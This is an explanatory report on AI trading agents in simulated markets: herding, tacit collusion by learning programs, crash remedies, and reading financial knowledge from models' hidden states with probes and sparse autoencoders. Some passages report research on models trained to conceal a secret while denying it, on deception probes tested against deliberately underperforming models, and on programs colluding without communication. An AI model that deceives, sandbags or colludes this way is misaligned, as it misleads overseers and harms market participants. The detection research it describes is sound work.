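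Simulated markets have been less calm when the value of the assets was less certain. According to *P1GPT* (2025), Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) put LLMs in a simulated market to test classical financial theories. His agents kept to the strategies in their prompts, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends, and the market had bubbles as well as periods of sensible prices. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes TwinMarket, in which LLM traders also read news and talk to one another on a simulated social network. That market had booms, busts and crashes, and rumours and trust in prominent voices led the group to behave irrationally. The calm in Henning and colleagues' markets may therefore be due as much to the simple setting as to the models.

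### Copying others and acting alike

Economists usually use "herding" to mean that traders ignore their own information and copy others. People often use the word more broadly, for any time many traders buy or sell together.

Suppose a share will be worth either £100 or nothing, with equal odds. Each trader privately receives a tip that is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, apparently because their tips were favourable, and a third trader's tip is unfavourable. The unfavourable tip cancels out one of the favourable ones, leaving a 70% chance that the share is worth £100 and an expected value of £70.

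If the price is still £50, the third trader should ignore the bad tip and buy. But if the price has already adjusted to the first two purchases, it is about £84:

£100 × 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ £84

Now the third trader should sell. Copying the first two would be a mistake, because the price already contains their information.

In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs made more rational decisions than the human subjects had, relying mainly on their private information and less on the market's trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following one another. But when they explicitly told the models to make decisions for profit, as a trading firm is likely to do, the models could be led to herd in situations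 where herding was profitable.

LLMs may therefore copy others less than people do and still make similar trades. The experiments give each trader a different tip, whereas thousands of agents using the same model may read the same headline at the same moment. They may then all sell, even if each relies only on its own analysis. In *LiveTradeBench*, most models increased their cash holdings after the market fell on 10 October 2025, even though each managed its own portfolio.

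The effect on the price is about the same whether the agents copied one another or reasoned alike, but the remedy differs. Hiding other traders' orders could reduce copying, but it would not stop agents from drawing the same conclusion from the same news.

### Collusion without communication

Agents can also affect one another by learning from the prices their trades produce. Hall's imaginary program Flo, which learns by trial and error to exploit other traders, resembles some real programs used in laboratory experiments. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built a simulated market in which learning programs take the place of well-informed speculators. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the results.

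Competing speculators trade heavily on what they know and move the price against one another. If they formed a cartel, they would trade less and earn more. In the simulations, the programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they often earned more than competing speculators would. When they did, prices contained less information, and other traders found it harder to buy and sell without moving prices.

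The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each one keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable every possible order is in every market situation. After each trade it updates one entry. Leaving out the allowance for future profits, the update is:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

Here α is the weight on new experience. The program mostly picks the order with the highest estimate and tries other orders less often over time.

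When there was little random trading in the market, the programs learned to punish one another. If one program traded so heavily that the price passed a certain level, the others responded by trading aggressively, and everyone's profits fell. The programs learned to trade less heavily to avoid this. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs colluded by mistake, which he calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program's table values a large order at £10 and a small one at £8, and both estimates are correct. It places a large order, the price happens to swing against it, and it loses £30. If α is 0.1, its new estimate for large orders is:

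0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = £6

After bad luck with large orders, the program switches to small ones. Once it has nearly stopped experimenting, it may never learn that large orders were better. Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect, because a program that overestimates large orders keeps placing them, and the results correct its estimate. If every program underestimates large orders, they all place small ones, as a cartel would. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism was strong enough, and the programs competed.

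In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented a further study by the three researchers, in which the programs have some ability to plan. These programs use coupled Q-learning to anticipate how a trade now will change the market later. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the simulated market also contains investors who buy when prices rise and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price.

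After good news, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above the share's value. This attracted trend-following investors, and the programs sold to them as the price fell back. They again did this without communicating. Holding back, as in the earlier result, makes a market less efficient. Inflating prices is more worrying for financial stability because it makes the market more volatile.

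Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before treating traders as colluding. Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change, because the programs colluded without either.

It is much less clear whether the experiments' results apply to LLMs. A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets and learns its strategy by trading repeatedly against the others. A rented LLM has been trained on text about cartels and price manipulation, but its weights don't change when a trade makes money, so it can adapt only through the results in its prompt or notes. It might collude sooner because its training already covered collusion, or refuse because its developers trained it to obey the law. An earlier article from Knowledge at Wharton attributes the shared learning errors to the foundation models that AI traders are built on, but these experiments didn't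 use foundation models, so they can't confirm this.

In the studies described so far, the closest evidence of collusion among LLMs comes from Lotfi and colleagues' electricity market, where GPT-5 mini sellers kept raising their prices. The price rises don't show that the sellers punished rivals for undercutting them, which would be stronger evidence of collusion.

Goldstein also argues that results from AI programs should transfer well to real markets, because a program can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning table, but an LLM may recognise that it is being tested. Even a Q-learning program might learn different behaviour in a market with different traders and rules.

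### When a shared model matters

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage ordinary clients' investments. The agents, which are not LLMs, form partly overlapping opinions about shares and then apply fixed rules to decide how much to hold.

Kohli based many of the settings on real data. The underlying share prices came from reshuffled blocks of actual returns on 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The largest AI vendor had 80.5% of the agents, matching its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and four smaller vendors had the rest. The correlation of 0.48 between different vendors' opinions came from Ross and colleagues. Kohli assumed that half of the agents sold shares when volatility rose above a target, that 30% halved their holdings after losing 15%, and that the agents managed 5% of the market in the standard case.

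With these vendor shares, two randomly chosen clients have a 66% chance of using the same vendor. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in opinions comes from each client's own circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then:

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

The opinions of millions of clients' agents are only as diverse as those of about two independent investors (1 / 0.49 ≈ 2). With an unlimited number of equally popular vendors, the equivalent number of investors would still be only 3.5.

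Crashes did not get worse when more agents shared a vendor, but they did when agents managed more of the market. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Another set of runs with apparently the same standard settings gave 2.0% instead of 1.4%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

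The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. If they all preferred Ford to Halden, Halden's price fell and Ford's rose, with little effect on the market as a whole. The agents sold everything at the same time when the same rise in volatility triggered their safety rules. Agents that checked these rules daily and traded immediately caused roughly one and a half to two times as much selling in the worst periods as a traditional automated adviser that reviewed its clients monthly, on different days.

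In Kohli's simulation, having more vendors reduced the fall in prices caused by a fault at one vendor, such as a faulty model update, but not the fall caused by false information that reached every vendor's agents. Kohli made one vendor's agents too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that vendor was dominant, 0.67% when it had 40% of the agents, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal vendors. When the false information reached the agents of all vendors, prices fell by 1.2–1.3% however many vendors there were.

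The finding that shared models don't worsen market-wide selling depends on the simulation's design, in which the shared model influences opinions about individual shares while separate rules determine when to leave the market. An LLM agent with full control of a portfolio would make both decisions. The models that raised cash in *LiveTradeBench* did so without a separate safety rule. If a piece of news led one widely used model to prefer cash to all shares, the result would look more like that of Kohli's test of shared false information.

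### Which remedies worked

Kohli tried several remedies in the standard market and compared each with an otherwise identical simulation. The table shows how the agents' effect on prices in the worst periods changed:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal vendors | 0% |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions (strongest version) | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
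| Limit on agents' trading when their orders pile up | −35% |
| Different safety thresholds for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading limit and different thresholds combined | −63% |

Making the agents' opinions more varied did not help, and adding noise to them caused so much extra trading that it cost clients up to 2.3% a year. Staggering the agents' sales helped a lot, at no measurable cost to clients. The combination still worked, with reductions of 59% to 70%, when Kohli changed 14 of the assumptions, such as how quickly prices recover.

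The best remedy depended on the agents' safety rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, different thresholds reduced the problem by 65% and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, while different thresholds had no clear effect. A regulator that required only one remedy could choose the less effective one unless it knew which rule most agents followed.

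Some of these remedies resemble the market-wide guardrails that regulators have proposed, but they act earlier. The limit on agents' trading applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trading and varied thresholds, because the agents' orders then rarely piled up.

The remedies are also easier to apply to rules than to LLMs. A wealth manager can set a selling threshold of 12% for one client and 18% for another. If an LLM decides when to sell, there may be no threshold to change, and varying the prompt's wording could alter its decisions in unintended ways. The firm could still spread the resulting orders over several days, since ordinary software places them. It could also have ordinary software decide when to cut losses and use the LLM only to choose between shares.

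### From simulated to real markets

All these simulations simplify the way people trade. In the markets of Ross and colleagues, a dealer always offers to buy and sell at prices within 0.5% of each other. In real markets in March 2020 and September 2022, much of the trouble was that dealers and other buyers could not absorb the sales. Kohli's market does become harder to trade in as volatility rises. When Kohli strengthened this effect in an extra test, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely, but all three survived with the combined remedies. So the size of a simulated crash can depend heavily on a setting that researchers can only guess.

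Cost partly explains why most simulations use either a few dozen LLMs or thousands of simple rules. Kohli's standard five-year simulation has about 3,000 agents and 1,260 trading days. If each agent were an LLM making one decision a day, one run would cost about $1 million at the 28 cents a call in the earlier example of an automated trading system, and Kohli ran 995 simulations. A cheaper model would lower the cost, but it might behave differently from the models that firms use. Small simulations also leave out most of the variety in real prompts, data and software, so real agents may be less alike than these experiments suggest.

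The simulations also largely leave out people. Human investors might soften a crash by buying when agents push prices too low, or worsen it by selling first because they expect the agents to sell. This omission is a particular weakness of Kohli's replays of past crises, because the prices in a replay already reflect the trades that real people and programs made at the time, and those traders would have acted differently if the agents had been there. In the replays, agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 fall in the 20 companies' shares by about 8.6 percentage points, from 39.7%. They would have made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

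Finally, the shocks in these simulations are limited to ones that researchers thought of. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) tested an LLM market with an interest rate cut, a burst of inflation and the arrival of a very large trader, and found its reactions consistent with real markets. The models' training data included many accounts of how rate cuts and inflation affect share prices, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar pattern. Researchers could test them on a less familiar case, such as a market in which a rate cut makes shares fall because investors take it as a sign of hidden trouble. If the agents still bought, they would be following the usual pattern instead of current prices, and a real market full of such agents could be slow to adjust when that pattern no longer applied.

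## Reading financial knowledge from a model's internal states

The experiments and simulations described so far all relied on what models wrote or the trading orders they placed. While computing an answer, a model also produces hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, which anyone who runs an open model can record. If these numbers contain an estimate of a company's debts or of the risk in a trade, a risk manager could learn something from them that the written answer leaves out.

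### How a probe works

A probe is a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from hidden states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model holds information about companies' total assets. The researcher gives it the unfinished sentence "The total assets of Halden Motors in 2022 were" and records the hidden state, h, of the last token at one layer. In a small model, h is a list of about 4,000 numbers. The researcher does the same for a few hundred companies whose assets are known, and fits this equation:

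ŷ = w·h + b

Here ŷ is the estimate and b is a constant. w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. If h had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the weights were 0.5 and −0.2 with a constant of 2, the estimate would be 1.5 − 0.2 + 2 = 3.3.

A probe usually has more weights than there are labelled examples, so countless sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and most of them would be useless for any other company. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses w and b to make this total as small as possible:

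Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α × (sum of the squared weights)

The known value for each company is y, and α sets the size of the penalty. The language model itself doesn't change.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on companies not used to fit it. If the probe ranks these companies well by assets, the model's hidden states for them contained information related to their assets. The researcher can also compare the probe's estimates with the figures the model writes when it completes the same sentences.

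### The Bank of England study

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), three researchers at the Bank of England, ran this comparison on a large scale in *Revealing economic facts*. They used prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" for 3,142 American counties, 401 German districts, 374 British districts, 244 European Union regions and 1,986 listed American companies. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and they took hidden states from the 25th of its 32 layers. For the regions, they held out whole groups at a time. For example, they tested the probe only on counties in states that were excluded from its training data.

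They scored both methods by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. A selection of the results shows how much the gap varied:

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets, US companies | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Return on assets, US companies | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio, US companies | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |
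| Mortgages 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment, EU regions | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Investment per employee, German districts | 0.12 | −0.05 |

The probe did better on 39 of the 46 statistics, the written answer did better on six, and they tied on one. Written answers did best on widely published figures such as population and unemployment. On more obscure statistics, the model tended to write the same few values for many counties, while the probe's estimates varied more but were rarely exact. Both methods did poorly on the price-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market value with its accounting value and matters more to many investors than total assets.

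With only 25 labelled examples, the probe beat the written answers on most statistics, by an average of 0.05. With full training data, its average lead on counties and companies was about 0.16 for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, so the larger model did not close the gap. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. Qwen's QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for the model it was built from, but a probe on the original model's hidden states beat both models' written answers on most statistics.

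Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe on every statistic except one and used it to estimate the missing one. Its estimates were usually worse than the model's written answers. They then trained the probe with those written answers as rough labels for the missing statistic. The new estimates almost always beat the written answers, by 0.07 on average, even though the training included no correct values for that statistic.

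All of these models are much weaker than the ones brokers and funds now rent. The study could not include the leading commercial models because their vendors don't give customers access to hidden states, so a fund that rents one can't probe it either.

### Knowledge that models hold but do not state

Researchers were looking for unstated knowledge well before anyone applied the idea to economic data. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues fitted a probe with no labels at all. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the hidden states for both. The probe gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p₁ and p₂, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

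(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 50%.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For example, if every question also quoted an analyst's opinion, the probe might learn to detect agreement with the analyst.

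Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) returned to labelled examples in *Inside-Out* and defined hidden knowledge precisely. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that gets four right scores 0.67. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states scores clearly higher than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

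On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, the probe scored 40% higher on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Rerunning a prompt many times is a good way to measure random variation, but it can miss information in the hidden states.

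However, other methods sometimes reveal what a model knows better than reading its hidden states does. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. A second, smaller model then tried to guess the secret. In two of the three settings, the most effective methods led to a correct guess more than 90% of the time. In these methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a revealing sentence and let the model finish it, without using its hidden states. Methods based on hidden states also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a question without computing anything about the secret.

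Some researchers now replace the probe with an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's hidden states. A manager could ask it whether the trading model had represented a company's debts, without needing labelled examples. But the oracle's answers need checking too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, inside some oracles, the signal behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to the signal for correctness. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on a model with a secret could leave the oracle unable to detect the concept it was supposed to reveal.

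### Probes closer to trading

Errors in reading company accounts bear more directly on a decision to buy or sell than total assets or county populations do. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) built a probe to detect such errors. Three open models answered about 6,100 questions, such as how much a figure had changed from one year to the next, on excerpts from large American companies' filings. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. Depending on the model, 15–23% of the confident answers were wrong.

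Wang measured how often each method would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Among the confident answers, the probe scored 0.70–0.77. The best signal from the models' outputs, such as token probabilities or the model's own verdict on its answer, scored 0.55–0.62. If staff checked the fifth of all Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe rated most suspicious, they would find 45% of the model's errors. They would find 37% by using the model's own verdicts and 20% by choosing answers at random.

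A probe that estimates when a model learned something could help with backtests, which can mislead if the outcome was in the model's training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six sets of material one after another. A probe could then distinguish items in the first set from items in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names that were not in the probe's own training data. But ordinary pretraining mixes text from many years, so the order in which a model learned two facts may be weak evidence of which event happened first.

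Researchers have also looked for a model's attitude to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derived directions in the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on choices between gambles. One direction came from the difference between risk-related and safety-related words. A model's preferences between simple gambles may not predict how large a position it takes as a trading agent.

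Expected returns are the most obvious target for a trader. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) averages the hidden states for all of a company's headlines on one day and uses ridge regression to predict the next day's return. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) applies a similar method to analysts' reports to predict returns over the following 12 months, and tests it on 2005 to 2023. It uses Llama 3, whose training data covers almost all of those years, so its results may have look-ahead bias. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) avoids this bias by using only models trained on text available at the time.

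A much simpler method captures part of what these probes find. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) sorted news by type of event and predicted each share's return from the average return after past events of the same type. These predictions were strong on their own, and adding hidden states improved them mainly in portfolios that gave small companies the same weight as large ones.

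The regression learned from past prices which kinds of news tend to come before a rise. The language model only supplied a detailed numerical description of the news, so none of these results means that the model itself forecast a particular return.

Barton and colleagues came closest to probing a live trading agent. They tested whether hidden states could identify positions that the exchange would later close by force. Their agents' model was available only through a vendor, so they fed the same prompts to a small open model and probed that instead. Flagging the riskiest 10% of 6,390 positions caught 71 of the 205 forced closures with the probe and 57 with a conventional model that used 25 measured features.

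The improvement was small and appeared only after the open model had read the order. Hidden states from earlier in the prompt added nothing, so the probe could help screen orders but could not detect danger before the agent chose one. Barton and colleagues also stress that their result doesn't show that the trading agent knew about the risk, because they probed a different model.

### Whether the information came from the model or the probe

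A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. This is easiest to see with words, since the same word may appear in both the training and the test data. A flexible probe could memorise that "profit" is a noun even if the hidden states contained nothing about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label and training a second probe to predict it. That probe can succeed only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

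selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right and 80% of the random ones, its selectivity is only 15 percentage points, and most of its apparent success could be memorisation. For numerical quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the cases and compares the errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error with true values ÷ error with shuffled values)

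A probe with an average error of 1 percentage point on unemployment, against 2 points with shuffled values, would score 0.5.

Shuffling the labels is a useful check on a probe, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's score comes from surface features of the text. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that probes for the time horizon of a text fell to chance with shuffled labels, and also when the researchers replaced the probe's direction with a random one. Wang's error probe also fell to about 0.5 with shuffled labels. But when Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, it still scored 0.625. Even an untrained network passes on surface features of the text, and some of these help to predict errors. The probe on the trained model scored 0.79 across all of Qwen's answers, which is 0.29 above guessing but only about 0.16 above the untrained network.

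More complicated probes carry more of this risk. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that powerful probes can fit a relationship that the language model doesn't compute. A simple linear probe can do this too. For most company statistics in the Bank of England study, a prompt containing only the company's name and the year worked as well as one that also named the statistic. The hidden state may therefore indicate only that a company runs supermarkets, not its cost-to-revenue ratio, and the probe may have learned from the labelled examples that supermarkets have high costs.

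If so, the claim in the study's title that LLMs "know more than they say" is true in the weaker sense that the model holds information from which someone with the right examples can estimate the ratio. The comparison with written answers is also uneven, because the probe learned from the correct values for other companies. Buckmann and colleagues tried putting five worked examples in the prompt, but on average this didn't improve the written answers.

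### Information present and information used

Even if the hidden states do contain a company's debts, the model may ignore them when it chooses a trade. One way to find out is to remove the information and see whether the decision changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes such a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the relevant direction and then deleted it. In the simplest version, the deletion is:

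new h = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) × w

Multiplying the new hidden state by w gives w·h − w·h = 0, so the same probe now returns the constant b for every company and can no longer read the debts. If the model's orders then change, it was probably using the debts. If not, it may not have used them, or it may have had another copy. Hochman and colleagues found such backup routes for most of the facts they tested.

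A probe can read information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the hidden states for the objects, but replacing those states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states for the objects changed the answer, even though a probe could find little information about the count in them.

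*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model. The researchers took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe. A risk manager who used the probe's largest weights to identify what drove the model would mostly have looked at the wrong features.

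The Bank of England study measured only whether information was present in Llama's hidden states. It shows that companies can be ranked by size from those states, but not whether a trading agent built on Llama would consider size in its decisions.

### Probes in unfamiliar conditions

A probe is itself a statistical model fitted to past data, so it can fail in a new market even if the language model doesn't. Suppose a fund trains a probe to measure market stress from two numbers in the hidden state, one for how far shares have fallen and one for how far bonds have risen. In the training data, the two numbers are always equal, and both match the level of stress. Any pair of weights that adds up to one fits perfectly, and the ridge penalty favours an even split:

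stress = 0.5 × (fall in shares) + 0.5 × (rise in bonds)

In a familiar panic, where shares fall by 3 and bonds rise by 3, the probe gives 3. But if shares fall by 3 and bonds fall by 2, it gives 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the market looks almost calm to the fund. The hidden state still contains both falls, but the probe subtracts one from the other, which no longer makes sense.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate whether a model's answer is reliable. The probes did well on familiar kinds of data but largely failed on others. In one comparison, the score dropped from 0.68 on familiar data to between 0.31 and 0.55 on other data. Combining probes with other measures of uncertainty helped much less when the change in data was large than when it was small.

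Even a modest change in the data can make a probe perform worse. When Wang trained the error probe on one set of questions about company filings and tested it on another, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below the scores of the simple output signals. Buckmann and colleagues fitted probes to figures for whole American states and applied them to counties. The probes worked for most statistics, but they ranked counties by population worse than random.

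Google DeepMind met the same problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New probe designs handled the long prompts, but the probes also needed more varied training data to work well across many kinds of input. Passing uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further. A trading agent's prompt might grow longer in a crisis as news accumulates, so a fund would need to test its probes on long prompts too.

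Researchers can sometimes improve a probe by restricting which patterns in the model's hidden states it uses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception and tested them on kinds of deception absent from the training examples. The probes had relied partly on surface features of those examples, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model judge which of the main patterns in the hidden states reflected deception in general, and kept only those. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and an ideal benchmark on a test involving reports about insider trading, but only 25% on a test of models that deliberately underperform.

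A fund could include past crises in the probe's training data. But a model's hidden states for news from March 2020 may contain traces of the later recovery, and the probe might learn to rely on those traces, which would be absent in a new crisis. The fund could also refit the probe once the new crisis begins. A few dozen labels may be enough, and a single day provides a return for every listed share. But those returns would all reflect the same day's market, and the fund would have to place its first orders before any of them were available.

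## Tracing and altering the concepts behind a financial prediction

A probe tests for something a researcher chose in advance, such as a company's debts. A risk manager who wants to explain an order would rather start from the order and work back to what produced it. Many firms already use tools that trace an output back to the words in the prompt. Newer methods trace it to concepts the model represents while producing the output, then change those concepts to see whether the output changes.

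### Crediting the words in the prompt

Shapley values, which the earlier Halden example calculated for the recall and the forecast, can also be calculated for each word of the headline. The value of word i is its average effect on the probability of "sell" over every order in which the words could be added:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with word i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of words, and f(S) is the model's probability of "sell" when its input contains only the words in S. The first bracket is the share of word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

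The headline has eight words, so an exact calculation needs 2⁸, or 256, versions of it. For a 300-word article, the number of versions has 91 digits, so software can test only a random sample. Many versions are also garbled, such as "Halden 40,000 keeps", and a model's output on them may be a poor guide to how it processes normal English.

The formula also uses only inputs and outputs. Suppose model C treats the recall as a repair bill that will reduce profits, while model D treats it as a sign that other investors will sell. If both give the same probability for all 256 versions, every word has the same Shapley value in both. Suppose the models then receive a headline that an insurer will pay for the recall. This removes the basis for model C's decision to sell, but not for model D's. To predict this difference, a manager would need to know what each model computed between the headline and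 the order.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

The intermediate steps are in the hidden states, where a single number rarely has a clear meaning because each concept is spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state h as a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first equation is the encoding. The function f sets negative values to zero, so only some of the entries, called features, are active. The second equation rebuilds the hidden state from the active features. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, d_j, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The language model itself stays fixed while training adjusts W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d to make this as small as possible:

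loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) uses a common variant that penalises the total size of the activations instead of their number.

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, (3.1, 4), and three possible directions: (1, 0) for "recall", (0, 1) for "debt" and (0.6, 0.8) for "company in trouble". Using "recall" and "debt" rebuilds the state exactly. Using "company in trouble" alone, with an activation of 5.06, leaves a squared error of 0.0064. The better choice depends on λ:

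| λ | Loss with "recall" and "debt" | Loss with "company in trouble" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0114 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0164 |

The autoencoder would produce two specific concepts at the lower penalty and one general concept at the higher penalty. The concepts researchers find therefore depend partly on the penalty they chose.

Features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most and ask another language model what they have in common. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that many features never become active and that broad, common features can absorb specific, rare ones. This absorption can make crises harder to study. For example, a feature for oil prices below zero might never separate from one for falling oil prices.

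### Why changing a concept is better evidence

Suppose a feature labelled "recession" is active in most articles that lead a model to predict falling share prices. Those articles also mention job losses and weak sales, so the model may be responding to these and ignoring the recession feature. A researcher can test this by leaving the prompt alone and adding the feature's direction to the hidden state:

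new h = h + α × d_j

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. If the forecasts become more pessimistic, the added direction must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. But this shows only that the model responds to the feature when someone raises it. To find out whether a particular forecast depended on the feature, the researcher has to switch the feature off for that input and run the model again. Very strong steering can also produce hidden states that the model would never reach by itself, and its behaviour in those states may be irrelevant to normal use.

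Researchers can also copy part of one computation into another. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) applies this method to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts about possible breaches of fair-lending law, one intact and one altered, and swapped internal values between the two runs. A handful of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, mattered most. This was an early attempt to find a circuit, a group of components that together produce an output, in a financial task. It located the components but did not fully explain what they computed, and GPT-2 Small is far too weak to trade with.

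### A brain scan of economic forecasts

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The latest version, from November 2026, uses a ready-made autoencoder to turn the 3,584 numbers of one layer's hidden state into 131,072 features, most of them unrelated to finance.

To find the useful features, they chose 46 economic topics, had GPT write short phrases about each, and recorded which features responded strongly to one topic and weakly to the rest. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the total. They checked the labels by raising the features for one topic at a time while asking the model to name three financial concepts. Raising "derivatives" produced words such as "option" and "straddle". The labels evidently match the model's vocabulary, though a feature that produces the right words might still play a different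 role in a forecast.

The model then read Wall Street Journal articles from 2000 to 2021 and judged whether each would raise or lower 14 economic quantities. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to a judgement:

contribution = activation × sensitivity

A feature's sensitivity is how much a small increase in the feature changes the log odds of "increase" against "decrease". If a feature has an activation of 4 and a sensitivity of −0.2, its contribution is 4 × −0.2 = −0.8, which cuts those odds by more than half. This is approximate because a feature's effect may not stay proportional to its activation.

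The concepts changed with the question, even for the same article. One article about a bank losing a client for exchange-traded funds also mentioned about 200 job cuts. The features that stood out most concerned passive investing when the question was about the S&P 500 and human resources when it was about employment. Across all articles, corporate finance made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment. For forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated company bonds, financial markets was the leading theme, at 31%.

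These concepts are sensible, but using them doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The model's forecasts of that bond rate had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of professional forecasters, compared with 0.59 for business investment.

The researchers also asked the model which topics mattered and compared its answers with the scan. The two agreed for some quantities but showed no significant relationship for four others, including the bond rate. Earlier experiments with planted hints give reason to distrust the model's answers. The scan could also be wrong, because it covers only one layer and only the features with economic labels.

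### What steering changed

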